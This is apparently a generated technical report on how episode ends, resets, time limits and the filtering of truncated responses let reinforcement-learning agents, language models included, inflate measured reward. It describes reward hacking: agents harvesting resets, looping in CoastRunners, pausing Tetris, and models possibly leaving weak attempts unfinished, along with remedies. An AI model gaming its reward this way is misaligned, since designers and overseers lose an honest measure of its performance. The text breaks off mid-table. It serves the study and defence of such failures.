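# Episode boundaries, resets and reward aggregation: how learning agents inflate measured reward, and rules that resist it

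## Episodes, returns and resets: the terms and a running example

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a score. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. Researchers have used these methods to play Go and video games, to control simulated robots and, at scale since about 2022, to improve large language models.

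In many of these systems, the agent collects a long string of small rewards, but the designer needs a single number to compare attempts during training and to judge the finished agent. Producing that number requires deciding where an attempt ends, how its rewards add up, and what happens when the surroundings return to a starting state. Each decision can leave the agent a way to raise the number without doing the task any better. This report uses "reset harvesting", a nonstandard term, to mean raising measured reward by causing, timing or exploiting resets and episode ends instead of doing the task better.

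### How an agent learns from rewards

At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a warehouse robot, the state might be the position of its arm and of every box. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In modern systems the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. Everything outside the agent is the environment. A reward function, usually written by the designer, sets how many points each action earns in each state. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2025) states the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The sum is an expected one because both the policy and the environment can involve chance.

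The value function gives, for each state, the reward the agent can expect from then on if it keeps to its current policy. A state can therefore have a high value before the agent has received any reward. For example, a robot standing beside a full crate has received no reward so far but is about to.

How does the policy improve? The simplest recipe is an algorithm with the name REINFORCE. Run one attempt, add up the rewards, and adjust the network so that the actions in that attempt become more probable if the total was positive and less probable if it was negative. This works, but noisily. Suppose every attempt earns between 90 and 110 points. Then the recipe makes all of them more probable, and a poor attempt gets nearly as strong a push as a good one. The usual cure is to subtract a baseline, such as the value of the state, and to use only the difference. That difference is the advantage,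 A. Against a baseline of 100, an attempt that scores 110 has an advantage of +10 and becomes more likely, while one that scores 90 has an advantage of −10 and becomes less likely. The update is then

θ ← θ + η · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the network's parameters, η for a small step size, and the last factor for the direction in which the parameters must move to make action a more probable in state s. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the result. The probabilities of all the actions in a state sum to one, so an equal push on every action cancels out on average.

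In this update, the designer's goals affect the network only through A. Changing how rewards are converted into a score changes A, and sometimes its sign.

### Where an attempt starts and stops

An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end. Gymnasium, an open-source library that connects environments to learning algorithms, has two basic commands, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe in *Gymnasium* (2024). "Reset" puts the environment into an initial state and begins an episode. "Step" carries out one action and returns a new observation and a reward. Only "step" moves the simulation forward, so a reset earns no reward and uses up no steps, which is harmless as long as nobody cares what happens between episodes.

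An episode can end by termination or truncation. Termination happens when the agent reaches a certain state, typically one that means it has succeeded or failed. Truncation happens when something external, usually a time limit, stops an episode that could have continued. The distinction matters when an algorithm estimates values. No reward follows termination, so the value of what follows is zero. If the episode was truncated, the algorithm uses an estimate of the last state's value to account for the reward that would have followed.

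Towers and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must complete a set number of laps. If the finishing line terminates the episode, the agent loses nothing for a crash that would happen just beyond it, so it learns to ignore that risk. If the line only truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race went on, so it drives somewhat slower but more safely near the end. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes treating a time limit on an open-ended task as a termination as a common mistake.

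Some tasks have no episodes. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, give inventory management and portfolio management as examples, since nobody can return a market to an earlier state. They also describe an intermediate case, in which resets happen but the rewards after a reset still count. A cleaning robot caught in cables might signal for someone to carry it back to its charging dock, then resume cleaning. The reset is part of the robot's ongoing task, so what the robot loses and gains from it both count toward the total reward.

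### Three ways to add up

Write r₁, r₂, …, rₙ for the rewards of an episode with n steps. The return is the single number made from them, and the plainest version is the sum:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The discounted sum gives later rewards less weight, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

For a task that never ends, the plain sum can grow without limit, but the discounted sum stays finite if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. Discounting also favours speed. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. We can also interpret γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step. With γ = 0.95 the agent plans for about 20 steps, and with γ = 0 it considers only the next reward.

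The reward rate drops the weights and divides by time:

reward rate = (total reward over N steps) / N, as N grows without limit

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis, lists three main objectives that a designer can set: the expected total reward, the expected discounted return and the average reward. An agent that does well on one may do badly on another. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that in continuing tasks, the average reward per step is the well-defined objective when a system has to approximate its values and policy instead of storing them state by state. It also disputes the common belief that the usual discounted algorithms maximise the average reward whatever the discount factor. The shelving robot below is a small counterexample to that belief.

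### When the agent is a language model

The same terms apply to language models with little change. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt together with the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy as the model itself. The reward is typically zero until the response is complete, when the model receives a single score, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nearly all training systems set γ to 1. An episode is one response, which ends in termination if the model produces an end-of-sequence token or in truncation if it reaches a maximum length.

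A language model is unusual in that it produces its own stopping signal, so the length of an episode is partly learned. In a board game, the rules largely decide when play ends.

For a model that uses tools, an episode is longer and has more parts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) treats it as a sequence of at most T turns. In each turn, the model calls a tool or runs code, and the environment responds. A verifier scores the whole sequence at the end. The training runs in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) allow up to 100 turns within a context of 131,072 tokens. *AgentJet* (2026), which presents a training framework for such agents, distinguishes the episode (the complete execution of a task) from the turn (one request to the model and its response) and from the sample that the trainer learns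 from. One episode may yield several samples. A trainer that ignores these distinctions can credit a reward to the wrong turn.

Where does the baseline come from? A value function for a language model usually means a second network of about the same size, which is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way round this, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question (64 of them in that work, though Murphy gives about 8 as a common number), and the group's own average serves as the baseline. If Rᵢ is the score of answer i, its advantage is

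Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four answers is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. When a single score covers the whole answer, every token in it receives the same advantage, including any that were poorly chosen. For tool-using agents, the same applies to everything the model wrote in the episode, while text returned by the tools serves only as context.

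Only score differences within the group matter, so if all four answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any reward function that gives most of a group the same score. On a very easy or very hard question, the scores hardly vary, and dividing by their small spread can make the update too large. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason.

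According to Yang and colleagues, methods of this kind, which adjust the policy directly without a learned value function, now dominate the training of language models. They depend on resets because every answer in a group has to start from the same state, so someone must be able to restore that state repeatedly. Murphy notes that this is fine for answering questions but much harder for an agent that changes things in the world as it works.

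### A robot that shelves items

In this example, a robot earns 1 point for each item it puts on a shelf. A reset takes one step, earns nothing, and puts five already shelved items back within the robot's reach. The robot shelves these five in two steps, then shelves one new item per step. The first episode also begins just after a reset.

The example compares two policies. "Stay" acts for 10 steps and then resets. It earns 5 points in the first two steps and 8 in the remaining eight, for 13 per episode. "Harvest" acts for 2 steps, earns 5 points, and resets as soon as the easy items are gone. Including the reset step, a full cycle takes 11 steps under Stay and 3 under Harvest, so the two can be compared over 33 steps, which is 3 cycles of Stay or 11 of Harvest.

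| | Stay | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Points per episode | 13 | 5 |
| Steps per cycle, reset included | 11 | 3 |
| Cycles in 33 steps | 3 | 11 |
| Points in 33 steps | 39 | 55 |
| Points per step | 1.18 | 1.67 |

Stay has the higher sum per episode, 13 to 5. Harvest has the higher total over 33 steps, 55 to 39, and the higher reward rate, 5/3 per step to 13/11. The robot, the shelf and the points are the same in every comparison. The ranking changes only because the sum per episode stops counting at the reset, while the other two measures continue through it.

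Discounting does not settle whether Stay or Harvest is better. Within a single episode, Stay has the higher discounted sum for any γ above zero, because its first two steps are identical to Harvest's and the rest can only add to them. If the sum continues through the resets, the result depends on γ. Suppose the robot shelves three of the easy items in the first step and two in the second. At γ = 0.9, the discounted sum is about 17.7 for Harvest and 13.7 for Stay. Below a γ of roughly 0.41, Stay's sum is slightly higher, even though Harvest still has the higher reward rate.

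This disagreement affects which policy training favours. If a GRPO group contains two Stay attempts and two Harvest attempts, scored by the sum, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 4, so each Stay attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each Harvest attempt gets −1. Scoring the same attempts by points per step, with the reset step included, gives each Stay attempt −1 and each Harvest attempt +1. The gap between the policies is about half a point on this scale, compared with 8 for the sum, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Training therefore favours Harvest as strongly as it favoured Stay under the sum.

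Agents do make trades of this sort in practice. Wan and colleagues took standard simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and Atari games, removed the time limits, and kept counting rewards across the remaining resets, with a penalty for each robot reset or lost life. On these continuing tasks, policies trained on them did better than policies the same algorithms learned from the ordinary episodic versions, because they chose actions that brought more reward but also more frequent resets. The researchers rightly count this as an improvement for their purposes. If the goal is to cover the most distance per unit of time, a robot that runs fast and sometimes falls over may well beat a cautious one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learning algorithms will accept more resets in exchange for more reward, but it doesn't show that doing so is always a fault.

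Which number the designer of the shelving robot meant depends on whether each reset brings new items, which the rewards do not record. If each reset brought five new items, say from a delivery van, then 55 points would mean 55 items put away, and Harvest would deserve to win. In our example, however, the five items were already on the shelf before the reset. Harvest puts the same five away eleven times, and even Stay's 13 points include five for work that somebody had done before. The rewards are identical in both cases. A designer who wants full shelves therefore needs a score that also accounts for what the reset restored, which neither the sum nor the rate does.

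## Deciding when an episode ends

The shelving robot gained from its resets because they put easy items back within reach. Even when a reset gives no such benefit, ending an episode can change what an agent learns, because the reward after termination counts as zero. Researchers model this as an absorbing state, which no action can leave and which yields no reward. Designers seldom write down these zeros because they add nothing to the sum, but they set the value of stopping. If the remaining rewards would add up to less than zero, the agent scores higher by ending the episode.

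### Quitting and lingering

Suppose a designer wants a robot to finish a task quickly, so the robot loses 0.1 points per step and earns 1 point for finishing. If the task takes 30 steps, finishing it scores −3 + 1 = −2. If the robot can also end the episode in one step, say by driving off the edge of the table, it scores −0.1, which is 1.9 points better than finishing. With the same step penalty and a 1-point bonus, finishing scores higher than quitting only if the task takes fewer than 11 steps. For a 30-step task, the bonus would have to be more than 2.9 points.

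The designer could correct this by subtracting 0.1 for each of the 29 steps that the robot skipped. Quitting then scores −0.1 − 2.9 = −3, so finishing is the better choice again.

If the sign is reversed, the robot earns 0.1 points for every step it stays in operation. Finishing at step 30 then scores 3 + 1 = 4, while lingering for 100 steps without finishing scores 10. Any attempt that lingers for more than 40 steps beats finishing at step 30. The matching correction is to give the robot that finishes 0.1 points for each of the 70 steps it did not use, which raises its score to 11.

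Both corrections score each episode as if it had lasted a fixed number of steps, H. If c is the reward per step, T the number of steps taken and B the bonus, the return changes from

G = cT + B

to

G = cT + B + c(H − T) = cH + B

The step reward now adds the same amount to every attempt, so its sign no longer matters, but a step penalty also no longer encourages speed. A designer who wants speed can penalize skipped steps only when an episode ends in failure. With H = 30, finishing at step 20 then scores −1, finishing at step 30 scores −2, and quitting scores −3.

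In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If episodes can end, it can change the ranking, because the constant is not added after the end, where reward counts as zero. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations or rewards, and show that, for a reward-maximising agent, this is equivalent to entering an absorbing state worth zero. If all rewards are zero or more, the agent avoids any action that is certain to end the interaction immediately. If the designer shifts the rewards so that all are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

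Some game-playing agents have put off finishing a task to keep collecting reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, describes an agent trained on the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average, and more than it could have earned by completing the course. The reappearing targets created a strong incentive to linger. In a StarCraft II benchmark from the same collection, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which could regenerate their shields. The agents let these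 units recover and damaged them again instead of destroying them.

A program can also stall to avoid a loss. Tom Murphy's *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013) presented a generic method for playing Nintendo games automatically. In Tetris, the program pauses the game when it is about to lose and never resumes it, according to a caption from the paper quoted in a reader's comment under Hackaday's *Teaching a computer to play Mario seemingly through voodoo* (2013). The program searches possible moves from saved game states and is not a trained agent, so the case shows only that the incentive to stall does not depend on a particular learning method.

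### When the agent learns its reward from demonstrations

A designer who writes a reward function can at least check its sign. This is harder in adversarial imitation learning, where the reward comes from a second neural network, the discriminator. The discriminator sees steps taken by an expert and steps taken by the agent, and estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert. The agent earns more for steps with a high D, which pushes it towards the expert's behaviour. Two formulas for the reward are common:

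r = −log(1 − D), which is always positive

r = log D, which is always negative

The rewards −log(1 − D) and log D both increase with D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behavior came from the expert. If the discriminator cannot tell the agent from the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere, the agent earns +0.69 per step under the first formula and −0.69 under the second. It therefore gains by prolonging any episode under the first and by ending it under the second.

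*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a three-state task. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A slower route goes from state 1 to state 2 and back, then follows the expert's path. Under the positive formula, each step from 1 to 2 earns 0.69, the step to the goal earns 1.10, and the step back earns about zero because the expert never takes it. With γ = 0.99, the direct route returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44, because on the detour the agent collects the reward for the expert's first step twice. The direct route would return more only if that first step earned less than about 2 per cent of what the last step earns, and here it earns 63 per cent.

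Lowering the discount factor γ does not help much. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, considered an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every expert action and nothing for any other. In that setting, an agent earns more by looping than by finishing for any γ above about 0.618. They call the tendency towards longer episodes under positive rewards survival bias, and the tendency towards early endings under negative rewards termination bias.

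Either bias can be mistaken for skill. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for hopping forward, and the episode ends if it falls into a bad pose. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward for every step and saw no demonstrations. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Someone who tested the algorithm only on Hopper could easily have concluded that it had partly succeeded at imitation. The same reward formula failed completely, despite 600 demonstrations, on two tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible or push one block next to another.

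Their remedy is to replace the silent zero with a learned reward. The algorithm adds an explicit absorbing state to the end of every terminated episode, the expert's as well as the agent's, and marks it with an extra input. The discriminator then gives this state a reward, rₐ, as it does for any other. The return from the last step onwards becomes

G = r(last step) + γrₐ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the multiplier on rₐ is 99, so a reward of 0.1 in the absorbing state is worth almost 10 points. If the expert's episodes end at a goal, the discriminator can learn that the absorbing state is typical of the expert, and the agent gains by finishing. If the expert never falls over, the absorbing state is typical of the agent instead and gets a low reward. This is the earlier correction for skipped steps, except that the demonstrations determine its size. With this correction, the robot arm learned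 quickly from the same kind of noisy human demonstrations.

Jena and colleagues object that a single absorbing state cannot distinguish between several ways of ending. A robot told to fetch a glass can end the episode by bringing it or by breaking it. If much of the expert's return comes from the absorbing state, the agent can collect nearly the same return through the wrong ending. They tested this in small grid worlds. In GoToDoor there are four doors, and opening any of them ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open a red door before a blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode in any case. In DistShift, both the goal and a strip of lava end the episode. DoorKey, for comparison, ends only at the goal (or at the time limit). These are the success rates:

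| Reward | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned absorbing reward | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In GoToDoor, the learned absorbing reward does little better than choosing a door at random. The objection seems sound, although each figure comes from only three training runs with 20 test episodes each. Jena and colleagues also used their own version of the algorithm, which updates the policy differently.

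Jena and colleagues recommend the formula in the last row as a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that early in training, the discriminator easily tells a clumsy agent from an expert, so D is low and the reward is mostly negative. In tasks where survival matters, agents then learn to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert. Jena and colleagues tested only tasks with a goal to reach, so their results do not show whether the formula works in other tasks. Giving each kind of ending its own absorbing state might address their objection more directly, but the designer would have to list the possible endings in advance.

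### Testing for the bias, and fixing the length

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a direct test for these biases. An agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every step earns +1, so the agent should keep the episode going as long as possible. In EarlyTerm−, every step earns −1, so it should end the episode at once. An algorithm that always prolongs episodes gets a perfect score on EarlyTerm+ and the worst possible score on EarlyTerm−, so both results are needed to reveal the bias.

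Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of nominally the same imitation algorithm, GAIL, on both tasks. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. A benchmark in which long episodes are good would therefore have ranked these implementations largely by incidental differences in their code.

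The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of such algorithms, goes further and advises against testing them on episodes of variable length. In CartPole, a standard task, the episode ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An algorithm can solve either task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative, since this determines whether it should avoid the ending or reach it. The rule for ending the episode therefore leaks information about the goal that the algorithm was supposed to infer from human data. A learned absorbing reward lets every algorithm exploit this leak equally well but does not stop it.

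The advice is to run every episode for the same number of steps. By default, the library stops with an error if someone trains GAIL, or certain other methods that learn a reward, on episodes of variable length. It doesn't check this for methods that copy the expert's actions one step at a time, because they never use the episode's length. The documentation allows exceptions when the ending is trivial and the task is hard. For example, if a robot must solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when it falls over, the ending leaks little information, though researchers should still disclose the leak.

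Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated humanoid robot whose episodes normally end when its torso drops too low. Researchers removed this rule while using an algorithm that searches for many different ways of moving. The robot fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground. This shows that the ending rule, not the physics of the simulation, had been preventing such gaits. Ordinary training might not lead to the same gait, because the algorithm was designed to find variety.

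Fixed lengths also have drawbacks. Continuing an episode after a fall uses extra computing time and adds a long stretch of thrashing on the floor, which makes the good steps before the fall harder for the algorithm to identify. Training with early endings is therefore reasonable when the designer knows the true reward and has checked its sign. The case for fixed lengths is strongest when the test is meant to show whether an algorithm can work out the goal for itself.

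### Deciding whether the clock is part of the task

Even when episodes have a fixed length, the agent has to learn what reaching the time limit means. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* treats two cases differently. In the first, the limit is part of the task, as in a 300-step race for distance, where nothing after step 300 counts. In the second, the limit is a convenience of training, as when the designer wants a robot that can walk indefinitely and uses 300-step episodes only to give it varied experience.

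If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. The paper's smallest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for 1 point. It can never leave B, and it loses 1 point on each further step there. With 10 steps in the episode, jumping at once scores 1 − 9 = −8, while jumping on the last step scores 1. An agent that sees only its current state cannot tell the first step from the last, so the best it can do is stay in A and score 0. If it also sees the number of remaining steps, it can learn to jump on the last one.

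A missing clock also corrupts the learning itself. Many algorithms learn the value of a state by bootstrapping, which means using their own estimate of the next state's value as part of the training target. Let v be the estimated value and s′ the next state. When the clock is part of the task, the target is

r, at any ending

r + γv(s′, steps left), otherwise

Without the clock as an input, the same state receives the target r if the agent reaches it on the last step and r + γv(s′) if it reaches it earlier, so the network learns a blend of the two that is wrong in both cases.

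If the limit is only a training convenience, reaching it is a truncation, and the target becomes

r, at a termination

r + γv(s′), otherwise, including when time runs out

The paper calls this partial-episode bootstrapping. Applying it to the length caps used in language-model training raises questions of its own.

A small grid shows the effect of each choice most clearly. A goal worth 50 points is in one corner and a goal worth 20 is in the opposite one. The agent loses 1 point for each move and nothing for staying put, and every episode lasts at most 3 steps. An agent with neither correction always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time, because the high values near the goals have spread to cells too far away to reach them. An agent with a clock goes to the nearest goal if there is time and otherwise stays put. An agent with partial-episode bootstrapping learns to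 head for the 50-point goal from every cell, although many of those routes take longer than any episode it has seen. All three agents had the same rewards and episodes, so they behave differently only because of how the algorithm handled the last step.

Larger experiments in the same paper gave similar results. They compared PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with a version that also received the remaining time as input, on 19 simulated control tasks. Adding the remaining time improved performance on many of the tasks, most clearly with γ = 1, where standard PPO often failed badly. On Hopper with 300-step episodes, the agent that received the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended. With γ = 1, some agents that didn't receive it learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright, which is survival bias under a human-written reward.

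The dive is the best policy if the race really ends at step 300. If the designer wanted a robot that keeps hopping, the dive exploits the boundary, because the robot would fall immediately after the time limit. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time. This depends on reliable value estimates beyond the limit. An agent that starts every short episode from the same point may never reach later states, so the paper recommends varied starting states.

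### Discounting can favour an early ending

So far, a reward or cost at each step has created the incentive to quit or linger. A discount factor can create one even if the only reward comes at the end. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed tasks in which the agent receives 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 otherwise. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the expected discounted return is

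γᴴ × probability of success

The factor γᴴ is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to succeed. If the episode instead stops as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, a success at step T is worth γᵀ, and the return depends on when successes happen as well as how often.

Suppose a careful policy succeeds 90 per cent of the time, always at step 100, and a hasty one succeeds 60 per cent of the time, always at step 10. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, the careful policy has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.366 = 0.33, and the hasty one 0.6 × 0.904 = 0.54. Training therefore favours the policy that fails four times as often. If every episode ran to step 100 before the agent received its reward, the careful policy would return 0.33 and the hasty one 0.22, so training would favour the careful policy.

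Discounting has the opposite effect on penalties, since an agent that is bound to fail gains by delaying the failure. With γ = 0.99, a reward of −1 for failing counts as −0.90 at step 10 but only −0.37 at step 100.

Adalat and colleagues also give a bound on the distortion for their success reward. To keep the discounted return within ξ of the true probability of success, it is enough to choose

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

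Keeping the gap to at most 0.05 for episodes of up to 100 steps requires a γ of about 0.9995. At the common setting of 0.99, the gap can be as large as 0.63. Setting γ to 1 removes the distortion, and the return stays finite because the episodes have finite length.

The PPO results suggest combining γ = 1 with a clock in the agent's input whenever the time limit is part of the task, since agents without a clock did worst at γ = 1. Adalat and colleagues' formal model also includes the elapsed time in the state. With γ = 1, however, a success-only reward does not favour speed. A designer who wants speed has to add an explicit penalty for each step, and must then make sure that the agent does not do better by quitting to avoid it.

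## Scoring attempts that run out of time or length

During training, a language model's responses have a maximum length, often between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, because long responses are slow and expensive to generate. This limit is usually a convenience for training and not part of the task. When a robot's episode is cut off by such a limit, partial-episode bootstrapping estimates the reward that would have followed. GRPO has no value function to make this estimate, and a verifier that checks final answers has nothing to check if the response stops before giving one. The trainer therefore needs another rule for unfinished responses. The choice of rule affects how long the model's responses become and sometimes whether it finishes them.

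### Three rules for unfinished responses

The simplest rule scores an unfinished response as a failure, with a reward of 0 or less. Some researchers use it to encourage brevity. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a response earns 1 if it is correct and no longer than a set threshold, and 0 otherwise. Models tend to adapt quickly. In the *PAEC* (2026) experiments, about a tenth of responses hit the 3,072-token cap at first, but the share soon fell and stayed low.

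The drawback is that the rule also penalises good reasoning. If a model needs 9,000 tokens for a sound solution and the cap is 8,000, it scores no better than if it had repeated one sentence until it ran out of room. *DAPO* (2025), which presents an open-source training system for reasoning models, treats this as noise in the reward and offers two alternatives. Overlong filtering drops unfinished responses from the update, so the model learns nothing from them directly. Soft Overlong Punishment lowers the reward gradually as a response approaches the cap. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the gradual penalty as

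penalty = λ · max(0, (length − safe length) / (cap − safe length))

With λ = 1, a safe length of 6,000 tokens and a cap of 8,000, a response of 7,000 tokens loses 0.5 points and one that reaches the cap loses 1. This gradual penalty removes the sudden drop at the cap, but a correct answer of 7,000 tokens scores half as much as a correct answer of 5,000.

Neither alternative is a safe default. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both with a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and found that neither helped. Filtering led to the longest responses, probably because nothing discouraged length any more. The gradual penalty led to the shortest responses, which limited how much the model explored.

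A trainer can also change the task so that cutting a response off at the cap loses less information. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) has the model solve several problems in each response and gives credit for every correct answer completed before the cap. Suppose three responses to the same three problems reach the cap with zero, one and two correct answers. They score 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the trainer can still rank them even though none finished.

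### How filtering changes the goal

Filtering looks neutral, since a response that the trainer ignores should not push the model in any direction. Whether it really is neutral depends on the baseline for the responses that remain. Consider two policies, with a score of 0 for every unfinished attempt:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts finished | 90% | 10% |
| Average score on finished attempts | 0.5 | 0.9 |
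| Average score over all attempts | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Policy A scores five times as high as B over all attempts, but B scores higher on the attempts that finish. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that one natural way of filtering trains the model to raise its score on finished attempts.

They study PPO, which trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value function used as the baseline. A trainer who filters out unfinished responses can drop them from the actor's updates, the critic's, or both. The derivation below covers dropping them from both. It treats a whole response τ as a single action and considers one prompt at a time.

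Let π(τ) be the probability that the model writes response τ, R(τ) its reward, and F the set of responses that finish. The probability of finishing is

P = Σ π(τ), summed over F

The critic learns by minimising its squared error, so its best prediction is the average of the rewards it sees. If it sees only finished responses, that average is

V = S / P, where S = Σ π(τ)R(τ), summed over F

This is the conditional score, 0.5 for policy A and 0.9 for B. To see how it changes as training adjusts the model's parameters, apply the quotient rule:

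∇V = ∇S / P − (S / P) · (∇P / P) = (∇S − V∇P) / P

Both S and P are sums over the same finished responses, so their gradients combine into one sum:

∇V = (1 / P) · Σ (R(τ) − V) ∇π(τ)

Finally, ∇π(τ) equals π(τ)∇log π(τ), which gives

∇V = Σ (π(τ) / P) · (R(τ) − V) · ∇log π(τ)

The factor π(τ)/P is the probability of a response among those that finish, and R(τ) − V is its advantage. The right-hand side is therefore the average actor update when the trainer drops unfinished responses from both networks' training data. The left-hand side is the gradient of the conditional score, so training raises V but does not directly reward a higher P.

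A model could even raise V without improving any answers. Suppose policy A makes 100 attempts, of which 45 are right, 45 are wrong and 10 are unfinished. If it can tell which attempts are going badly and lets those run past the cap, the only finished attempts are the 45 right ones. The conditional score doubles from 0.5 to 1, while the score over all attempts stays at 0.45.

The result is exact only under simplifying assumptions, including a perfectly accurate critic. In practice, PPO gives each token its own advantage. Filtering shifts the critic's target at every token in the same way, but the update doesn't necessarily equal the gradient of the conditional score. An experiment was needed to show whether the problem arises in real training.

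### The EasyPPO experiments

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model, on 200 programming problems whose solutions earn graded scores instead of a pass or fail. Each batch contained 512 responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and the critic trained for 30 steps before the actor's updates began. Three runs differed only in how they handled unfinished responses.

With filtering for both networks, the average reward among finished responses rose, but the share of unfinished responses approached 1 and the reward over all responses stayed low. Without any filtering, reward collapsed repeatedly. The researchers also compared the three rules on competition mathematics, with an 8,192-token cap. Filtering for both networks again led to more unfinished responses, and scores declined in training and on AIME24, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition.

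These results fit the derivation, but they don't show that the model learned to leave weak attempts unfinished. The conditional score doesn't depend on the finishing rate, so responses could also have grown past the cap simply because exceeding it carried no penalty. Separating the two explanations would require letting the unfinished responses continue and checking whether they were worse than the finished ones.

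The repair is to filter only the actor's updates and let the critic see every response. Its prediction then becomes the average over all attempts, V_all, and the average actor update becomes

∇V + (V − V_all) · ∇log P

The second term raises the probability of finishing whenever finished responses score better than the overall average. If unfinished responses earn 0, then V_all = PV and the term's coefficient is (1 − P)V. This coefficient is 0.05 for policy A and 0.81 for policy B, so the effect is strongest when most attempts fail to finish.

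Actor-only filtering still does not train for the score over all attempts. That score is PV, and its gradient, divided by P to put it on the same scale, is

∇V + V · ∇log P

The coefficients here are 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. Actor-only filtering therefore gives B most of the push towards finishing it should have, but A only a tenth. This shortfall matters less for a policy that nearly always finishes, because it has little to gain from finishing more often.

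On the programming problems, actor-only filtering was the most stable of the three rules and reached the highest overall reward, but the share of unfinished responses jumped near step 160 and reward fell. When the researchers repeated the training from three different starting points for the critic, two runs collapsed. On competition mathematics, actor-only filtering at first performed about as well as training without filtering, then also collapsed.

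Zhou and colleagues trace much of the remaining instability to noise in the critic's training data. If half the responses to a prompt finish and score 0.8, and the other half don't finish and score 0, the standard deviation is 0.4, even though every finished response is equally good. Prompts with highly variable rewards produce large critic updates and can outweigh the other prompts. EasyPPO therefore divides each prompt's weight in the critic's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. It also splits each batch into four parts for the critic and limits the size of each part's update separately, so that an outlier affects fewer responses. With these additions, none of three runs collapsed.

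FrontierCS is a programming benchmark, and Search-R1 tests question answering with a search tool. The best validation scores below are each from a single run, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME24 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without filtering | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
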